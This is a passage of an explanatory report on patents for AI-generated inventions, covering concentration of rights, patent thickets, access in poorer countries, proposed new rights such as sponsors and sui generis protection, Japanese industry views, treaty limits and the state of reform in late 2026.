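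The disavowed study was the only one that appeared to measure directly whether AI increases patenting, and none of the studies above replaces it. Its disavowal is not evidence that AI fails to increase patenting.

### How a few companies could collect the rights

#### Filing first and filing widely

A company that owns both the best model and the computers to run it can search for inventions before anyone else, and it does not have to release the model. Patents generally go to whoever files first, so a lead of a few months could be enough to secure them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a small number of organisations could acquire rights over enormous numbers of possible discoveries and so obstruct later research.

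Few companies can afford to compete for that lead. IFI Claims cites an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would together spend about $741 billion in 2026 on building AI infrastructure, 75 per cent more than in 2025. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), the advantage can grow because better computers produce better models, which attract customers, whose payments buy the next generation of computers.

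A large model cannot test a catalyst or recruit patients, though. If Tomašev and colleagues are right that testing is now the main constraint, companies with laboratories and experience of clinical trials will keep much of their bargaining power. Patent law also makes it hard to claim a large class of molecules after testing only a few. Power is most likely to concentrate in companies that have both the models and the laboratories, or enough money to buy whichever they lack.

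#### Thickets

A patent thicket is a set of overlapping patents that a company must license before it can sell a product. Suppose any manufacturer of the product in the worked example needs licences from two patent owners, who set their royalties separately. Each ignores how its royalty reduces the other's sales. Both charge about 27 per unit, and the price rises from 60 to about 73. Buyers gain 356, compared with 800 under a single owner. The two owners together earn about 1,422, which is also less than a single owner would earn. With five owners, the price would reach 87.

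One company that owned all the patents would charge less than several companies that each owned one. Concentrated ownership and patent thickets are different problems, and reducing one can make the other worse. Large companies often avoid thickets by licensing their patents to each other. A new company with no patents has none to offer in return, so a thicket can protect established companies from new competitors even when no single company dominates.

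Freilich and Rai fear that AI drug companies are adding to this kind of problem by patenting molecules too early. Other companies may avoid a molecule because it is already patented, and the owner may fail to find a partner to develop it because the molecule has had too little testing. IPKat disagrees, arguing that patent law does not require animal tests and that most of the matched patents lacked them too. It adds that a prospective partner will look at all of the company's data, including what is not in the patent, and that a company that only wanted to keep others away from a molecule could publish the structure without paying for a patent.

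IPKat is right that a patent with little animal data does not prove that the molecule will go undeveloped. But its last point doesn't apply to a company that wants to charge others to use the molecule, because publishing it would not allow that. A molecule can also go undeveloped unintentionally, if a start-up runs out of money after obtaining its patent. To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to track how many of these molecules reach clinical trials.

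#### Secrecy

Refusing patents would not necessarily spread the benefits more widely, because some companies would choose secrecy instead, as *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) points out. A secret is worth most to a company that can use it without help. A chemical manufacturer can use a new process in its own factory and tell nobody, while a university spin-off has to find a manufacturer and explain the process before the manufacturer will pay. Even with a confidentiality agreement, that is riskier than offering a licence to a published patent.

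Patents also help small companies raise money. Rai cites a 2020 study by Joan Farre-Mensa and colleagues, which found that receiving a patent helped American start-ups attract venture capital, and that the first patent mattered most. Abolishing patents on AI-assisted inventions could therefore hurt the start-ups that compete with large companies.

#### Shares taken by contract

An AI provider with no patent rights in a customer's discovery can still bargain for a share of the income from it, as OpenAI's chief executive has suggested. JD Supra's *Key IP Licensing Considerations for AI Drug Discovery Platforms* describes a hypothetical negotiation in which the platform's owner wants service fees and perhaps rights in new intellectual property, while the drug company wants to own the compounds or have exclusive use of them. The result depends on each side's alternatives. The drug company can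 refuse to share its income if five suppliers offer similar models. But if only one model can solve the problem, its owner could take a share of the income from discoveries across many industries without holding a patent on any of them.

### What limits concentration

The human-inventor rule makes mass filing riskier. A company could have a model design 10,000 molecules overnight, but for each one it wanted to patent, it would need a person who could plausibly claim to have invented it. Patent offices rarely check inventorship, so the rule does more to weaken patents in court than to prevent companies from getting them. A small competitor that cannot afford a lawsuit may pay for a licence or stay out of the market even if the patent is invalid.

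The rule also favours some large companies over others. A drugmaker whose chemists choose, alter and test a model's suggestions can honestly name them as inventors, while a fully automated laboratory may have no one to name. As long as courts enforce the inventorship requirement, an AI company that wants strong patents has a reason to hire scientists or work with companies that employ them.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) uses a mathematical model of economic growth in which new research companies enter the market when AI becomes cheaper relative to other research costs, and stay out when it becomes more expensive. This result is simulated rather than measured, but it suggests that competition among AI providers affects competition in the industries that use their AI.

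Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it harder for providers to raise prices or demand royalties. DeepSeek released such models and, according to IFI Claims, holds no patents on its technology. A chemist who has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever its developer does later. But a competitor with a stronger model may still file for a patent before she does, and she needs computers to run hers.

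Patents also expire after 20 years, although if science speeds up, many patented inventions will be obsolete well before then. For the few that everyone still needs, a 20-year patent could hold back more follow-on research than it does now. A company that keeps making discoveries can also replace its old patents with new ones.

Governments can limit an owner's control of an invention before the patent expires. The TRIPS Agreement lets a country issue a compulsory licence, which allows others to use a patented invention without the owner's consent in return for payment. American law lets the federal government use any patented invention, and the owner can then claim compensation. But governments have used these powers mostly for medicines, and a patent licence does not include know-how the owner kept secret.

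Competition authorities can block mergers and punish companies that abuse a dominant position. But owning many lawfully obtained patents is not in itself an abuse, and European courts have forced dominant companies to license their intellectual property only in exceptional circumstances. Cases can also take years. Competition law is better suited to preventing a large AI company from buying its main rival than to preventing it from making more discoveries than anyone else.

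### From controlling a market to political power

Some writers expect far greater concentration than in the worked example. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) considers what may happen when AI systems do most of the research that improves AI. Companies would need fewer human researchers, which could leave fewer people in control of AI development and reduce society's oversight of it. The paper cites Tom Davidson and colleagues, who warned in 2025 that a small group with exclusive access to very advanced AI might use it to seize political power. Today, a leader who wants to do something seriously wrong needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse or tell the public.

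Patents play little part in this argument. A group with a far better model could use it to plan, persuade, write software or design weapons without owning rights in anything the model produced. It would probably prefer secrecy, since a patent application discloses to competitors and governments what the applicant can do. Musk has said that "patents are for the weak", and IFI Claims could find no patents held by his company xAI.

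A patent gives its owner little power to resist a government, because it has effect only through a state's courts, and the same state can license it to others or change the law. The owner of the only effective treatment for a disease has great power over patients and health budgets, but the patent does not give it the power to command an army or cancel an election. Most evidence about patents concerns control of a market rather than control of a country.

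They are still linked, because patent profits can pay for lobbying, and a government may hesitate to regulate a company that supplies its medicines, software and military equipment. Oversight is harder still when the government lacks independent knowledge and relies on the company for expertise. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* argues that researchers without industrial-scale computing may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about their most advanced systems, even though they are legally free to.

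Patents could slightly reduce this danger because they make companies publish what they have invented. But a patent on a drug discloses the drug, not the model that found it, so the public may learn about thousands of discoveries and little about the system behind them. Extreme concentration of power, if it happens, will probably come from exclusive control of that system. Stricter inventorship rules would do little to prevent this, and could encourage the system's owners to disclose even less.

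### Access in poorer countries

High prices do the most harm where people have the least money. Suppose buyers in a poorer country also want the product from the worked example, but demand there is P = 40 − Q, so nobody will pay more than 40. If the company charges 60 everywhere, it sells nothing in that country. If it sets a separate price there, its most profitable price is 30. It then sells 10 units and earns 100, and buyers gain 50. With competition, the price would be 20 and buyers would gain 200.

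*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) notes that patents can make medicines too expensive for many patients even when the medicines cost very little to produce. It suggests reconsidering the balance between rewarding inventors and sharing knowledge if AI speeds up innovation.

In the example, a compulsory licence in the poorer country would cost the company at most 100, compared with the 1,600 it earns in the richer one, and nothing if the company had planned to charge 60 everywhere. Companies sometimes keep prices high in poor countries because they fear that traders will resell cheap units elsewhere or that richer governments will demand the same discount. In that case, the licence would save lives with almost no effect on the incentive to invent, provided the cheap copies stayed in the country.

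Because patents are national, a company that never patented a drug in a poor country cannot stop anyone from making it there. But many poor countries have no suitable factory and have to import the drug from a country where it may be patented. WTO members changed the TRIPS rules to allow compulsory licences for export, but the procedure is cumbersome. Its best-known use was a Canadian company's shipment of HIV medicine to Rwanda in 2008. The poorest WTO members do not have to protect pharmaceutical patents until 2033.

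A drug invented by AI alone should have no valid patent in any country that requires a human inventor. Generic manufacturers could then supply poor countries much sooner, subject to local approval and any regulatory exclusivity. That helps only if somebody pays for the trials and the drug is simple enough to copy without the developer's know-how.

Cheaper discovery could help most with diseases that occur mainly in poor countries. In the example, a company that could earn only 100 from such a disease would not spend 1,500 on research, with or without a patent, but it would break even if the research cost 100. The trials would still need other funding, such as from a government or charity, because a patent on a drug that patients cannot afford earns too little to cover the cost of trials.

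## Proposals for new rights and rules

Most reform proposals would give someone the rights in an AI-generated invention, which today has no legal inventor and so no owner. A few would leave it free for anyone to use.

| Proposal | Who would hold the right? | How long? | What must the applicant disclose? | Who would gain most? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI named as inventor | The AI system's owner | 20 years | The invention and the AI's role | AI companies, unless contracts provide otherwise |
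| Human deemed to be the inventor | Whoever the statute picks, or their employer | 20 years | The invention | Whoever the statute picks |
| No inventor named, or a "sponsor" | The applicant or sponsor | 20 years | The invention and, with a sponsor, the AI's role | The applicant or sponsor |
| Rights given to the user | The company using the AI | Depends on the type of right | Depends on the type of right | Companies that use AI |
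| Separate right for AI-generated inventions | The user, or several contributors | Perhaps ten years or less | The invention, perhaps also the AI's methods and data | The holders, but for less time |
| No exclusive right | Nobody | – | Nothing | Buyers and competitors, if the invention becomes public |

### Ordinary patents without a human inventor

Thaler's lawyer Ryan Abbott wants patent applications to name the AI system as inventor and the patent to go to the system's owner. In *I Think, Therefore I Invent* (2016), he argued that computers were already meeting the requirements for inventorship. In a letter to the USPTO, Abbott (2019) wrote that his rule would keep the record accurate, make it clear where ownership starts, and stop people from taking credit for a machine's work. He said such false credit does not harm the machine but devalues the achievements of real inventors. He would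 also apply the rule to joint inventions by a person and an AI system.

He argues on economic grounds that patents on the output would make inventive AI more valuable, so people would build more of it. Without them, a company might use slower human researchers just to qualify for a patent.

Most companies now rent their AI, so Abbott's rule would give the patent on a drug company's molecule to the AI provider, though he accepts that the two could agree otherwise. OpenAI and Anthropic have clauses that assign their rights in output to customers. Under his rule, those clauses could transfer a valuable patent, and the providers would have a reason to charge for the transfer or remove the clauses.

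As a fallback, Abbott suggested that the law could treat the AI's owner, user or programmer as the inventor, even if that person did nothing inventive. Applicants could then name a human without lying. British copyright law has a similar rule for computer-generated works, whose author is the person who made the arrangements necessary for their creation. But it isn't obvious who makes the arrangements for an AI-generated molecule. It could be the chemist who wrote the prompt, the manager who paid for the model or the company that trained it. Abbott's fallback would also give somebody the undeserved credit that he objects to.

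A third option is to grant the patent without naming any inventor, as Thaler once asked the EPO to do. The law would then need another way to decide who may apply, or anyone who heard about the invention could claim it. WIPO's *Getting the Innovation Ecosystem Ready for AI*, a guide for governments, suggests naming a "sponsor", such as a person who trained, developed, owned or operated the AI system. A country could also let companies be sponsors. The application would record what the AI contributed, and the sponsor would be responsible for the patent.

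Allowing patents on AI-generated inventions without a human inventor would remove the reason to name a fictitious one. But the AI's trainer, owner and operator may be three different companies. If Japan gave the patent to the operator and the United States gave it to the trainer, different companies could hold the patents on the same molecule in the two countries.

All of these proposals would grant full 20-year patents. In the earlier market example, where research became much cheaper, buyers would therefore get none of the savings until the patent expired.

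### Should the owner or the user get the patent?

In 2018 the legal scholar W. Michael Schuster argued that the AI's user should get the patent rights. His argument relies on the economist Ronald Coase's reasoning that if bargaining cost nothing, a right would end up with whoever valued it most, regardless of who held it first.

Suppose a drug company rents a model and expects to find a molecule whose patent would be worth $10 million. If the drug company gets the patent automatically, it will pay up to $10 million for access to the model. If the model's owner gets the patent, it can charge very little for access and sell the patent to the drug company afterwards. Either way, the drug company ends up with the patent.

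Because bargaining is expensive in practice, Schuster would initially give the right to the party most likely to end up with it. A company that sells access to AI seldom knows which outputs are valuable in its customers' industries. If it owned their inventions, it would have to monitor the customers, who would have a reason to hide their best results. *Artificial Intelligence & Innovation* (Dornis, 2020) supports Schuster's conclusion and adds that the "user" should be whoever has the right to decide how the AI is used, which is normally the employer rather than the chemist who operates it.

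Abbott objected that if users got the inventions, a company like IBM might restrict access to its best AI. Dornis replies that the price of access would rise until it compensated the developer. This is plausible if only one company has a suitable model. If five companies have equally good ones, competition should push the price towards the cost of running them, and the drug company would keep most of the $10 million. Giving the right to the user therefore spreads the gains beyond the AI companies only if those companies compete.

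### A separate, weaker right

Some writers would leave patent law alone and create a *sui generis* right, a new kind of legal right made for one subject. In *Artificial intelligence is breaking patent law* (2022), law professor Alexandra George and AI researcher Toby Walsh call theirs "AI-IP". They suggest that protection could last for less than 20 years if AI-generated inventions are quicker and easier to make. Legislators could divide the rewards among the AI's developer, the person directing it and the owner of its training data.

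Sharing the rewards could make the invention harder to use. If all three parties had to agree to every licence, any one of them could block a manufacturer that the other two wanted to deal with. Giving each party a fixed share of the income would avoid this, provided that one of them could grant licences alone. Somebody would still have to decide how much each dataset contributed to a particular molecule.

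Dornis has a more detailed plan. It borrows from utility models, the short patents that countries such as Germany, China and Japan offer for smaller inventions. His right would work as follows:

- It would last ten years or less, perhaps with different periods for different products.
- The office would register it without checking that the invention was new or inventive, and the owner would have to prove this in court before enforcing it.
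- Anyone who made the same invention independently could use it, even if they did so after the owner had applied.
- Researchers might be free to experiment with the invention.
- Courts might award only money, and not order a competitor to stop.

The independent-invention rule would matter a great deal if many companies used similar models. A competitor that asked its own model for a better catalyst and got the same answer could use it, while one that copied the catalyst from the register could not. Limiting protection to copying is reasonable when discovery costs little. But courts would need to determine whether the competitor's model had found the answer independently or taken it from the published application.

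Registration without examination is more worrying. Dornis points out that fewer than 2 per cent of US patents have ever led to a lawsuit, so courts would have to examine only a small share of the new rights. But a small manufacturer facing 5,000 unexamined rights may abandon a product without going to court. The limits Dornis proposes on what owners can do would reduce this danger but not remove it.

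The plan would also work poorly for medicines. If a drug takes ten years to develop, a ten-year right that starts when the company applies would expire just as sales began. Starting the period when a regulator approves the drug would solve this, but regulatory exclusivity already provides much the same protection.

The hardest problem for any weaker right is that companies may avoid it by naming an employee as inventor and seeking a 20-year patent instead. WIPO's guide notes the risk that applicants will choose the wrong kind of right, and suggests making patent applicants explain how they made their inventions.

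In 1996 the EU created a *sui generis* right that gives companies that invest in databases 15 years of protection for the contents. When the European Commission evaluated the right in 2005, it found no proven effect on database production. An industry directory listed 3,095 European entries in 2004, almost the same number as in 1998. The right still exists. This is a reason to give any right for AI-generated inventions an expiry date that legislators would have to vote to extend, although it does not prove that such a right would fail too.

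### No exclusive right at all

Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid and Xiaoqiong Liu argued in 2018 that AI systems can be the true inventors of what they produce, but that nobody should get exclusive rights as a result. According to WIPO, they consider being first to market, open-source tools and social recognition better rewards than patents. They also argue that patents cannot easily divide the reward among the many people behind an AI system. If AI-generated inventions multiplied, the cost of getting permission to build on them would rise steeply.

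This would benefit buyers most when an invention is cheap to find and test. It would also help competitors and researchers, who could improve a published invention without a licence. Drug trials would still need regulatory exclusivity or public money to pay for them, and some inventions would stay secret.

Yanisky-Ravid and Liu's proposal is formally close to the present law in most countries, which companies can avoid by naming an employee as inventor. Companies could avoid the proposed rule in the same way unless officials or competitors could find out what the AI had done.

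#### Has anyone shown that new rights are necessary?

The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich objects that the need for new rights is unproven. It argues that because exclusive rights always have drawbacks, supporters of a new right should first show that companies would invest too little without it.

WIPO's guide helps explain why such evidence is hard to find. It separates the legal question of whether AI leaves people with too small a role to be inventors from the economic question of whether AI makes research so cheap that patents are unnecessary. The answer could be yes to the first and no to the second. The guide found no sign that companies were spending less on research overall, but it predates the UK Supreme Court's 2023 judgment and the much stronger models that followed.

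Dornis argues on economic grounds that protection is needed. If anyone can copy the drugs that a model discovers, he reasons, customers will pay less for the model and developers will build fewer models. This is a prediction, and he accepts that evidence is needed to set the right level of protection. Large American technology companies are spending heavily on AI infrastructure even though courts in many countries have rejected machine inventors, so there is little sign of a general shortage of investment in AI. Specialised models for drug discovery could still lack investment.

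This evidence is limited, since companies may be investing because they expect to get ordinary patents by naming their employees as inventors. If courts started to cancel many of those patents, investment could fall, which would strengthen the case for a new right. The institute's objection is a good reason not to create the new right yet, but governments should keep collecting evidence.

### Smaller changes

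#### Making applicants disclose AI use

A duty to disclose AI's role in an invention would not change who owns a patent or how long it lasts. It would help competitors challenge doubtful patents and give researchers the data they lack on how often AI invents. But under present law, an applicant who truthfully reports that AI did all the inventing loses the patent. The duty would work better alongside a deemed inventor, a sponsor or a weaker right, because an honest applicant would still get some protection.

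#### Protecting earlier users

Prior-user rights could be clearly extended to AI-generated inventions. This would protect, for example, a factory that secretly uses a process its AI system found. If someone else later patented the process, the factory could normally keep using it until the patent expired, without having to publish anything. Buyers might benefit a little from having two producers instead of one. The patent owner would lose some income but could still stop everyone else from using the process.

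#### Raising the inventive step

A higher inventive step would mean fewer patents, which would help buyers and competitors. Examiners would judge the result and not its origin, so the requirement would not depend on applicants being honest, as a special rule for AI-generated inventions would. But George and Walsh, like Abbott, expect that widespread AI could leave almost nothing inventive enough for a patent. Dornis opposes Abbott's plan to judge inventions by a standard AI system, partly because a company with a weaker system might never get a patent, even for a lucky and surprising result.

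#### Sharing the money

Other schemes would leave patents as they are and share the profits. Under the "windfall clause" that Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies would promise to give away part of any extremely large profits, for example those above 1 per cent of world output. The promise would cover profits from AI of every kind, and nobody would need to know who had invented what. But 1 per cent of world output is more than $1 trillion a year, far more than a successful AI-designed drug would earn, and the profits of a drug company that merely used the AI would not count.

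A 2011 bill by US Senator Bernie Sanders would have created a public prize fund, equal to 0.55 per cent of national output, to pay the developers of new medicines, while letting generic manufacturers compete immediately. The bill did not concern AI and never became law. A similar fund could pay for an AI-designed drug whether or not a person had invented it, and patients would pay competitive prices. Taxpayers would bear the cost, and officials would have to decide how much each drug was worth.

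### What Japanese companies and experts want

The most detailed recent evidence on what patent users want comes from the study Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting carried out for Japan's patent office. Between June and September 2025, the researchers interviewed two carmakers, four electrical and information-technology companies, an electronic-equipment maker, two drug companies, a chemical company and a research institute. They asked the 11 organisations to set aside current law and consider whether patents should cover inventions an AI system makes autonomously.

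Neither side had a majority, as four said that protection for AI-generated inventions was necessary and four said that it should not exist. The count of supporters excludes those who said that protection was unavoidable because nobody could tell these inventions apart from human ones, and those who assumed that a human had played some part. Support in practice may therefore be a little higher than the count suggests.

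Opinions differed by industry. Drug companies worried about recovering their development costs, while an electrical or information-technology company feared that rich foreign AI developers would obtain enormous numbers of patents and threaten Japanese businesses. Both concerns are reasonable. A right limited to products that require expensive safety trials might address both, although treaties make such a limit difficult.

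The organisations agreed much more on prior-user rights. Most thought that a company already using an invention made autonomously by AI should be able to continue after someone else patented it. They reasoned that the right exists to protect people who have used an invention or prepared to use it, not to reward the inventor, so it makes no difference that the inventor was a machine.

In January and February 2026 the researchers also interviewed the five legal experts: four professors and a former presiding judge of the Intellectual Property High Court. They too accepted prior-user rights. Many thought that the word "invention" in Japan's Patent Act could already cover what an AI system makes. The result would still not be patentable, because the inventor must be human.

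This reading would have practical advantages. If an AI system's output could not be an "invention", it would be harder to use as prior art or as the basis for a prior-user right. One suggestion was that Japan should not expressly exclude such inventions now, so that it could respond quickly if other countries began to protect them.

The experts mostly agreed with the organisations that, for now, applicants need not disclose their use of AI. Some noted that Japan has never required extra proof from applicants that they did not take an invention from someone else, and saw no reason to treat AI differently. That comparison is weaker than it looks because an AI system, unlike a person, cannot complain that its invention was stolen.

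Eleven organisations are too few to represent Japanese industry. They also answered a year before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, and might see autonomous invention as more urgent now.

### What the treaties allow

Neither TRIPS nor the Paris Convention defines an inventor. WIPO explains that TRIPS has no inventorship rule of its own but requires WTO members to respect the inventor's right under the Paris Convention to be named in the patent. A country could therefore probably name an AI system, treat its user as the inventor, or name nobody when no human invented anything.

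TRIPS is a bigger obstacle to giving AI-generated inventions less protection, because it requires 20-year patents for "any inventions" that meet its conditions. A country can add a ten-year right for AI-generated inventions that do not qualify for patents. But if AI-generated inventions count as "inventions" under TRIPS, offering only the ten-year right, or no protection, might violate the treaty.

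No WTO panel appears to have decided whether TRIPS requires countries to grant patents on inventions without a human inventor. Most countries that have ruled on such patents refuse them, which suggests that they do not think TRIPS requires them. But the EPO's appeal boards and many of the Japanese experts accept that AI can produce an "invention" in the legal sense, which would help a country that wanted to bring a WTO complaint.

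The European Patent Convention bases entitlement on the inventor and requires applicants to name one. The member states could change this at a conference, where three-quarters of those voting would have to agree. The European Patent Office's Administrative Council, on which all member states sit, could also change it, but only by unanimous vote and only to match a new patent treaty or EU law. The Convention does not stop a country from creating a separate national right, as Germany has done with utility models.

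| Change | TRIPS and the Paris Convention | European Patent Convention |
|---|---|---|
| AI named as inventor, with its owner or user as patentee | Probably allowed | Needs revision |
| Human deemed to be the inventor | Probably allowed | Probably needs revision |
| No inventor named, or a sponsor | Probably allowed if no human invented anything | Needs revision |
| Separate right in addition to patents | Allowed | Countries can create their own |
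| Only a weaker right, or none | Uncertain | No revision needed |
| Prior-user rights | Allowed within limits | National law decides |
| Higher inventive step | Allowed if it applies to all fields | EPO boards could raise it through their decisions |

TRIPS also forbids discrimination between fields of technology, so a country could not easily grant 20-year patents for AI-generated drugs but five-year patents for AI-generated software. A separate right outside the patent system would give countries more freedom, but it would probably fall outside the Paris Convention's priority rules, which give applicants a year to file abroad. Countries might also refuse the new right to foreigners whose own governments did not offer it. George and Walsh therefore want a treaty on AI-generated inventions, perhaps with a specialist international court so that companies would not have to fight the same case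 in many countries.

Requiring applicants to disclose their use of AI could conflict with the Patent Law Treaty, which generally prevents its members, including the United States, Britain and Japan, from adding to the international rules on the form and contents of an application. Patent offices may already request information about inventors, and a question about AI might be acceptable as part of that. If not, the members could agree on an exception. New disclosure duties are possible. In 2024 WIPO's members adopted a treaty that requires applicants to disclose the origin of genetic resources used in their inventions, though it took more than 20 years to negotiate.

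A windfall clause would not conflict with any of these treaties, because it does not change patent rights. A prize fund would be compatible with them if companies could choose between the prize and a patent, but abolishing patents on medicines would violate TRIPS.

### Where reform stands

By early December 2026, none of the governments discussed here appeared to have adopted a special right for AI-generated inventions or changed its patent statute to allow machine inventors.

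Japan has the most active official discussion. *AI as an Inventor of Patents* (Yabe, 2025) reports that the government's 2025 intellectual-property programme asked a patent advisory committee to reach conclusions. In the programme, the government did not rule out crediting an AI system as inventor, and considered whether this could depend on the system's ability to set a problem, choose a solution and judge the result. The committee planned to study the effects of legally recognising AI inventors. MLex's *Japan patent panel to revisit AI, cross-border invention rules* reports that the committee will discuss AI again, but no amendment appears to have followed.

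**The United Kingdom** held a consultation from October 2021 to January 2022. The UK government's *Impact assessment* listed options including no legal change and a wider definition of "inventor", and expressed no preference. In June 2022 the government decided to leave patent law as it was, because most respondents thought AI could not yet invent without human help and because it preferred to seek international agreement first. The first reason is much weaker now than in 2022, but no new bill appears to have followed.

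**The European Union** can do little about European patents by itself, because the European Patent Convention is not EU law. In October 2020 the European Parliament opposed giving AI systems legal personality, partly because of how that would affect human creators. The European Commission does not appear to have proposed a right for AI-generated inventions.

**The United States** has changed only the USPTO's guidance. Congress could change the word "individual" in the Patent Act, but the Constitution empowers it to grant exclusive rights to "inventors". Abbott thinks that term could include an AI system, but acknowledges that no court has decided the question. No bill to recognise AI inventors appears to be close to passing.

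**WIPO's patent committee** is still gathering information. At its November 2025 session, experts discussed policy options for AI inventorship. According to WIPO's *Summary by the Chair* (2025), the committee then ordered a report on those options and a discussion with patent practitioners and industry representatives. Some member states wanted the next session's work limited to fact-finding, without trying to make national laws more alike, but one disagreed.

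WIPO's *Draft Agenda* (2026) scheduled the report and the discussion for 2 to 6 November 2026. No decision to start negotiating a treaty on AI inventorship had been reported by early December. Agreement would be difficult because members want different things from the committee. Third World Network reported that at WIPO's annual meetings in July, developing countries stressed their freedom to use the exceptions in TRIPS, especially for public health, and wanted more attention to technology transfer.

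A few days after the committee's session, WIPO held its first *Global Forum on IP and AI* in Geneva. *世界知识产权组织召开首届知识产权和人工智能全球论坛* (2026), a report in China's intellectual-property newspaper, 中国知识产权报, describes a programme covering patents, trademarks, copyright and trade secrets. Governments could compare ideas at the forum, but only the member states can agree to a treaty.
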